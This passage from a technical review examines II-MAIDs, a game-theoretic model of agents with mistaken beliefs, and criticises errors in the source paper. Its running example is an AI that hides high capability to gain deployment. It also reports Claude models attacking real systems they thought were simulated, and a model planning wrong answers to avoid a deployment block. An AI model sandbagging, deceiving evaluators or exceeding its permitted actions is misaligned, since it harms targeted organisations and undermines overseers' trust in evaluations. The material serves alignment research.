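The agent calculates its expected utility by averaging its utility across the games it thinks possible, weighted by its beliefs. Suppose the AI always reports "low" and believes the human will deploy any system that does so. It then expects a utility of 1. If the real human deploys only honest systems, the AI averages 0.8, because the human rejects it in the 10% of cases where its capability is high.

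Policies also have to cover situations that an agent considered impossible. A human who expected to see only a report might be shown the capability as well, and would still have to decide. Foxabbott and colleagues could have avoided such cases by requiring every agent to give every situation a nonzero probability, but then they could not have represented the AI's misplaced certainty.

### The equivalence with game trees

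Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to *incomplete information extensive form games*, which are built from trees. They adapt these games from *Games with incomplete information*, a textbook chapter by Maschler, Solan and Zamir that drops the common prior and takes the players' beliefs as given. The adaptation replaces the chapter's one-shot games with trees, so that players can move in sequence. It also needs a rule for grouping information sets from different trees when a player cannot tell them apart.

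Equivalence here means that every strategy in the tree version matches a policy in the II-MAID, and that each agent expects the same utility from both, by its own beliefs. Policies that differ only in situations the agent thinks it can never reach count as the same. The proof goes through four steps:

1. Convert each MAID into a tree, or each tree into a MAID, with the method that Hammond and co-authors had already developed.
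2. Copy the beliefs across, so that an agent gives each converted game the probability it gave the original.
3. Pair up the information sets that have the same observations and actions, and copy the action probabilities from one to the other.
4. Check that each information set is reached with the same probability as its partner, so that the expected utilities agree.

Because of the theorem, existing results about trees also apply to II-MAIDs. The main result is that an II-MAID has a Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many subjective MAIDs, every variable has finitely many values, and no agent forgets what it has seen or done. Finiteness can matter in such games. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) describes a game with finitely many actions that has no equilibrium when the model includes every possible hierarchy of beliefs. The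 paper uses a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which agents must respond well under every belief they might have held, not only those they do hold.

The equivalence also means that II-MAIDs can describe only situations that the trees can. As with MAIDs, their advantage over the trees is that a reader can find the AI's mistake by looking for the missing information link.

The matching has a gap, however. In the tree version, an agent's strategy can depend on its beliefs as well as its observations, whereas an II-MAID policy depends only on observations and available actions. This makes no difference in the evaluation game, because the human the AI imagines sees less than the real one. But suppose the AI knew that the human could see its capability and was wrong only about what the human wanted. The real and imagined humans would have the same information sets, so the II-MAID would make them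 act alike even though they want different things. The proof does not account for this because it matches only the parts of a strategy that correspond to the agents' actual beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues avoid the problem in the version they use for predictions, where each subjective MAID has its own policies.

### Earlier models of beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's theory already allowed players to be unsure about payoffs, available strategies and what other players know. It also gave each player a *type*, which determines the player's beliefs about the other players' types. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* explains, this generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for every type. Harsanyi assumed a common prior in most of his paper, but not all of it.

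The closest earlier model is in Gal and Pfeffer's *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014). Each node of the network is a whole MAID that represents one view of the game. Special variables record which MAID each agent thinks another agent is using to make a decision. The network can contain loops, so it too can represent endless beliefs about beliefs. In one example, a baseball manager believes a runner is slow but thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the rival manager believes the runner is fast.

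Foxabbott and colleagues write that these networks assume a common prior and that II-MAIDs drop it. This is wrong, or at least misleading, because Gal and Pfeffer explicitly relax the assumption and show how with the baseball example. The evaluation game would also fit their format, with one MAID for the honesty test, which the human would use to decide, and one for the capability test, which the AI would use.

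Gal and Pfeffer also show how to convert any such network into a single, larger MAID by copying variables for each agent whose beliefs differ. In this sense, an ordinary MAID can represent mistaken agents. But the larger diagram doesn't distinguish real events from those an agent only imagines, and Gal and Pfeffer say that even a simple example produces a complicated diagram that is hard to understand.

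Unlike II-MAIDs, Gal and Pfeffer's networks separate what an agent ought to do, given its beliefs, from what it will actually do, so they can represent a manager who gives in to social pressure. Gal and Pfeffer also tested a network as a rock-paper-scissors player that estimated how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning. It beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition, although the researchers had disabled one program's habit of falling back on random play when it was losing. Foxabbott and colleagues report no comparable test of II-MAIDs.

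Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a single agent's planning problem. In their interactive POMDPs, an agent has beliefs about the physical world and about models of the other agents, which may include those agents' own models of others. It updates these beliefs as it observes more, and chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. II-MAIDs do not include this ongoing updating of beliefs.

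In an interactive POMDP, one agent's model of another can include the other's possible actions, what it can observe, how it thinks the world changes and what it wants. The human could use such a model to represent the AI's mistake. Foxabbott and colleagues say that II-MAIDs go further by letting agents disagree about the structure of the game, not just about one another, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. An interactive POMDP does describe the problem from only one agent's point of view, while an II-MAID includes every agent's view and the real game.

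That separation, too, has a precedent in the *games of awareness* that Gal and Pfeffer describe, where an analyst's game represents reality and each player may have a different game in mind. II-MAIDs are new in that they combine an objective model, unrestricted beliefs and the diagrams that Ward and others already use for deception, and connect the result to established theory.

### A recent case

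Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Foxabbott and colleagues' paper predates these incidents, so applying their model here goes beyond what they wrote.

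An II-MAID seems at first to fit this case well. The objective model is a game with real victims, while the testers and the AI are both certain that the game has none. Neither believes the objective model, unlike in the evaluation game, but the definition of an II-MAID allows this.

It is hard to tell what the AI believed. Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and later regretted making such strong claims on that basis. It found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By Ward's definition, this suggests that it believed it was in a simulation, since proof to the contrary changed its behaviour. But an agent that is only hedging can also meet that definition,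 so the model may have thought the systems were probably real and kept attacking anyway. An II-MAID needs a probability for each possibility, and these probabilities cannot be determined from the incidents.

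## Predicting what agents with mistaken beliefs will do

An II-MAID records what each agent believes, but predicting behaviour also requires a rule for getting from beliefs to policies. Foxabbott and colleagues first try Nash equilibrium, the usual rule, and find that it allows behaviour that no agent would have reason to expect. They then propose a new rule, *recursive best response*.

### Nash equilibria and the objection to them

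In a Nash equilibrium of an II-MAID, each agent's policy is a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. The equivalence with trees implies that a finite II-MAID has at least one equilibrium if every agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it forgets nothing. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that equilibria exist. The theorem applies because agents may randomise, so a small change in a policy changes expected utility only slightly.

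The problem arises in games that an agent considers impossible. In the evaluation game, the human's policy also covers the capability test that only the AI believes in. Nothing the human does in that test affects the human's own expected utility, so any behaviour there, however foolish, can be part of a best response.

Foxabbott and colleagues give an example of a Nash equilibrium that violates common knowledge of rationality, the assumption that all agents act rationally, know that the others do, and so on without end. The AI always reports "low", while the human deploys only honest systems in the honesty test and acts at random in the capability test. The human cannot do better, and neither can the AI, because it expects the same random treatment whatever it reports. But the AI believes it is in the capability test and thinks the human believes this too. A rational human in that test, facing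 an AI that always reports "low", would deploy it, because deployment has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and refusal has a value of 0. The AI therefore has no reason to expect random behaviour.

The problem is worse than the example shows. If the imagined human ignores the report, every reporting policy is a best response for the AI, including honesty and always stating the opposite of the truth. The real human can respond to any of these policies by deploying only when the report is true. Every reporting policy is therefore part of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept cannot be used to predict what the AI will report.

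A stricter concept, *Bayesian equilibrium*, would exclude the random human, because it also requires a human who believes in the capability test to respond well. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that finite games in their tree version have such an equilibrium. They do not extend the concept to II-MAIDs, which describe only the stage at which agents already have their beliefs. Bayesian equilibrium would still not determine what the AI reports. In one equilibrium, the AI always reports "low" to a human who deploys after "low". In another, it always reports "high" to a human who deploys after either report.

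### Recursive best response

The new method works only if beliefs about beliefs stop at some level. At the bottom is a *depth-0* subjective MAID, in which every agent but one has a fixed policy. The agents with fixed policies have no beliefs and cannot adapt, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem with no opponents to predict. Each higher level consists of beliefs about the levels below it. The solution then works upward:

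1. Take an agent whose beliefs concern only depth-0 games, and compute its best response.
2. Replace that agent's beliefs with the policy just computed, which makes the hierarchy one level shallower.
3. Repeat until every agent in the real game has a policy.

An agent that moves several times plans by starting with its last decision and working backward. This could fail if the agent is unsure which game it is in, because its last decision in one game might look just like an earlier decision in another. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that at least one decision comes last in every game where the agent might face it. With perfect recall, each later decision has more information links than the one before, so a search for a still later decision must end.

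They model the evaluation game with three levels. At the bottom, they assume the AI thinks the human expects honest reports.

1. The imagined human, in the capability test, expects honesty. Deploying is worth 1 after "low" and −5 after "high", so this human deploys only after "low".
2. The AI expects that response and wants to be deployed, so it always reports "low".
3. The real human foresees this and can see the capability. Deploying is worth 1 if the report is true and −5 if it is false, so the human deploys only if the report is true.

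This is the outcome that seemed natural from the start. Foxabbott and colleagues' numbers give the following expected utilities for each side, though they do not calculate these themselves.

| Case | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's forecast, in the capability test | 1 | 0.4 |
| The real result, in the honesty test | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The real result if the AI reported honestly | 1 | 1 |

The AI's mistake therefore costs it 0.2 and the human 0.1.

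The 0.4 in the table depends on high capability being rare. If high capability has probability $q$, deploying an AI that always reports "low" in the capability test is worth $(1-q)-5q=1-6q$, which is positive only when $q$ is below 1/6. When $q$ is 0.1, even a human who knew the AI always reports "low" would deploy it, so the AI's plan does not depend on deceiving the human. When $q$ is 0.2, deployment is worth −0.2, so the plan would work only on a human who trusted the report.

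The same reasoning applies to an AI that is unsure which test it is taking. Suppose a highly capable AI assigns probability $r$ to being in the honesty test. It expects $1-2r$ from reporting "low" and $2r-1$ from reporting "high", so it hides its capability when $r$ is below one half. The suspicious AI described earlier, with $r=0.2$, would still hide its capability.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 that resembles such a switch. According to the documentation, a high biology score would prevent deployment, and the model planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct answers. An II-MAID could represent the model's beliefs before and after the switch, but not what changed them, because beliefs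 are fixed when the game begins.

### Attempted and successful deception

Foxabbott and colleagues mention that researchers have used such diagrams to study deception, but they do not define it, so checking Ward's conditions against their solution goes beyond their paper. The case to check is the one where the AI is highly capable and reports "low".

In the capability test, which the AI believes is real, the human responds to the AI's report by deploying the AI. The AI intends this, because honest reporting would give it only 0.8 on average, but honest reporting with guaranteed deployment would give it 1, the same as always reporting "low". The human falsely believes that the AI's capability is low, because they would also deploy the AI if they observed low capability and would refuse if they observed high capability. The AI does not share this belief, since it has observed its own capability.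 All of Ward's conditions for deception hold, so the AI deceives the human in the AI's model.

The imagined human expects honest reports and so is sure, wrongly, that the capability is low. In the war game that Sahbane and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the attacker knew that weak defenders also defend, and acted on the probabilities.

In the objective model, the human sees that the capability is high. Under Ward's definition, an agent cannot be wrong about something it directly observes, so the human has no false belief and there is no deception. The condition on intention also fails, because the human actually refuses, which the AI did not want.

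Comparing the two models separates attempted deception from successful deception. The AI tried to deceive a human who could in fact see the truth. A single causal game cannot show both facts, because a diagram of the honesty test leaves out what the AI was trying to do, and a diagram of the capability test includes a deception that never took place. Ward and colleagues needed two diagrams for Louis and his uncle for the same reason. An II-MAID contains both models, so one could say that an agent attempts deception if the conditions for deception hold in the situation it believes to be real, and succeeds if they also hold in the objective model.

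A failed attempt to deceive still matters to an evaluator, because the same AI would fool a human who could not check its capability. But the proposed definition gives a clear answer only when the agent is certain which situation it is in. If an AI thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is in the capability test, it would be deceiving the human in one situation it considers possible but not in the other, and the definition would need a rule for whether that counts as an attempt.

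### What the prediction depends on

The AI hides its capability in this solution because it thinks the human expects honesty. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that honesty may be the default expectation, or that the AI may think the human is not treating it as an agent with goals of its own. Other assumptions at the bottom change the prediction:

| Reports the AI thinks the human expects | Imagined human deploys after | AI reports | AI's real utility | Human's real utility |
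|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Low" only | Always "low" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Opposite of the truth | "High" only | Always "high" | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random | Either report | Anything | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The second row is far-fetched, but the method does not exclude it. Similar sensitivity appears elsewhere in game theory. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the "email game", in which knowledge of any finite depth leads to a different outcome from common knowledge. It also reports a more general result about *rationalizable* actions, which are those an agent could choose while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. If the possible payoffs are varied enough, a small change in higher-order beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. In the capability test, always reporting "low" and always reporting "high"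 are both rationalizable, and which one is predicted depends on the assumption at the bottom.

Stopping after a few levels is reasonable when modelling people. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) cites evidence that human strategic reasoning seldom goes beyond three levels. But a modeller also needs to know what the agent assumes at the last level, which is hard to find out for an AI system.

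The method guarantees that the agents above the bottom respond rationally to what they believe, which is more than Nash equilibrium guarantees. Foxabbott and colleagues write that their solution is also guaranteed to respect common knowledge of rationality, but this is too strong. The agent at the bottom follows a fixed policy whether or not it is a good one, so an agent that models it that way is not treating it as rational. In the evaluation game, for example, the AI thinks the human expects it to admit to high capability and lose the deployment it wants.

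Ties are another difficulty. In the last row of the table, the imagined human deploys the AI after either report, so the AI has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The method lets the modeller pick any of the tied policies, then assumes the agents above can predict that choice. Depending on the choice, the real human might deploy the AI every time or never.

The method also assumes *open-mindedness*. For every combination of observation and available actions an agent could face, it must give a positive probability to at least one game where that combination can occur. The agent need not believe in the real game, so the mistaken AI meets this condition. A human who was certain of seeing only the report, and then saw the capability too, would violate it. II-MAIDs can represent this kind of surprise, but recursive best response cannot be used to predict what the surprised human would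 do.

The method can still fail when open-mindedness holds. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects it always to report "low". To predict the human's response to "high", the method needs the human's expected utility given a report that the human thinks has no chance of occurring, which is undefined. Open-mindedness does not prevent this because it concerns whether the diagram allows an observation, not whether the other agents' policies ever produce it.

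### An error in weighing the possible games

When an agent is unsure which game it is in, the formula for its best response contains what looks like a mistake. After observing $o$, the agent chooses the action $d$ that maximises

$$\sum_{S'}P_i(S')\;\mathbb{E}_{S'}[U\mid o,d]$$

where the sum covers the games in which the agent could observe $o$. The weights $P_i(S')$ are the agent's beliefs before the observation. But an observation is evidence about which game is real. A rational agent would multiply each weight by the probability of observing $o$ in that game. The published conference version by Foxabbott and colleagues has the same formula as the preprint.

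For example, in a capability test, the AI has high capability with probability 0.5. The human believes the AI reports honestly with probability 0.75 and always reports "low" with probability 0.25. The AI reports "low".

| | Honest AI | AI that always reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Human's belief before the report | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a "low" report | 0.5 | 1 |
| Human's belief after a "low" report | 0.6 | 0.4 |
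| Value of deploying after a "low" report | 1 | −2 |

With the earlier beliefs as weights, deployment is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so the human deploys. With the updated beliefs, it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the human should refuse. The formula does not account for the suspicion that a "low" report should itself raise.

It also conflicts with the definition of expected utility elsewhere in the paper. Under that definition, a policy of deploying only after "low" is worth −0.125 to the human before any report arrives, and never deploying is worth 0. The error is simple to correct and doesn't affect the solution to the evaluation game, because each agent there is certain of a single game. But it does matter when an evaluator suspects an AI of hiding its abilities.

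### Rival approaches and later work

Hypergame theory has dealt with mistaken players since the 1970s. As Trencsenyi and colleagues explain, each player has a perceived game, which may leave out some of the real players, actions or payoffs. Higher-level hypergames add what each player thinks the others perceive. One solution concept, the *hypergame Nash equilibrium*, requires a set of strategies to be an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. This would exclude the natural outcome of the evaluation game, in which the human deploys only after true reports, because in the AI's version the human cannot tell which reports are true. Recursive best response avoids the problem because it lets the real human and the imagined one act differently.

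Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, also drop the assumption that players know the game and know that the others are rational. Their "belief forest" is a graphical structure that displays and compresses chains of beliefs about beliefs, and players assign probabilities to its trees. Bai and Zhong demonstrate it on a hat puzzle and on the Huarong Path, a Chinese story in which a fleeing general sees smoke on a road, assumes it is a bluff, takes that road and is ambushed. An II-MAID compresses such chains differently, by letting situations refer to one another.

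Another approach, the *causal Bayesian game*, gives players private beliefs about which causal diagram is correct. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) refines this approach, but only for cases where no agent's decision directly affects another's. This excludes the evaluation game, where the human decides in response to the AI's report. According to the paper, higher-order beliefs may also cause significant complications.

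Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, focus on how much computation is needed. Their agents also reason about one another recursively, but with limited rationality, and the framework uses statistical techniques and approximations to keep the problem computable. Foxabbott and colleagues do not analyse how the computation required by their exact method grows with the number of levels. They leave applying II-MAIDs to real AI systems to future work.

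Kovařík and colleagues model AI evaluation with a more conventional game, in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and decides whether to deploy another. The AI may be unable to tell testing from deployment, but all the players agree on what the game is, so an ordinary game tree is enough. Kovařík and colleagues use the game to examine arguments that a system is safe. Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would misbehave on a random 1% of tasks. Passing 1,000 tests would then cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. The calculation fails if the AI can recognise a test and behave well until deployment. In Kovařík and colleagues' game, the AI gains an advantage by knowing its situation, whereas in the evaluation game it loses by misjudging it.

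The follow-up closest to Foxabbott's own work is *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), by Friedl and colleagues, including Foxabbott's co-author Ward. The paper is about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. The preprint of the II-MAID paper had described this problem as a promising use for the new diagrams.

Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on an AI's answers cannot guarantee honesty if the training process does not favor some agents over others that are equally capable. For example, an AI trained to label computer code as correct or incorrect might learn to give the right label or the label a human reviewer would give. If the reviewer makes no mistakes in training, both policies receive the same reward. They produce different labels later, on code with bugs too subtle for the reviewer to notice.

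The proof uses one diagram for the real environment and another for the AI's beliefs about it, but it assumes that the reviewer's beliefs about the environment are correct. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic, say that removing it would require Foxabbott's framework, and leave this to future work.
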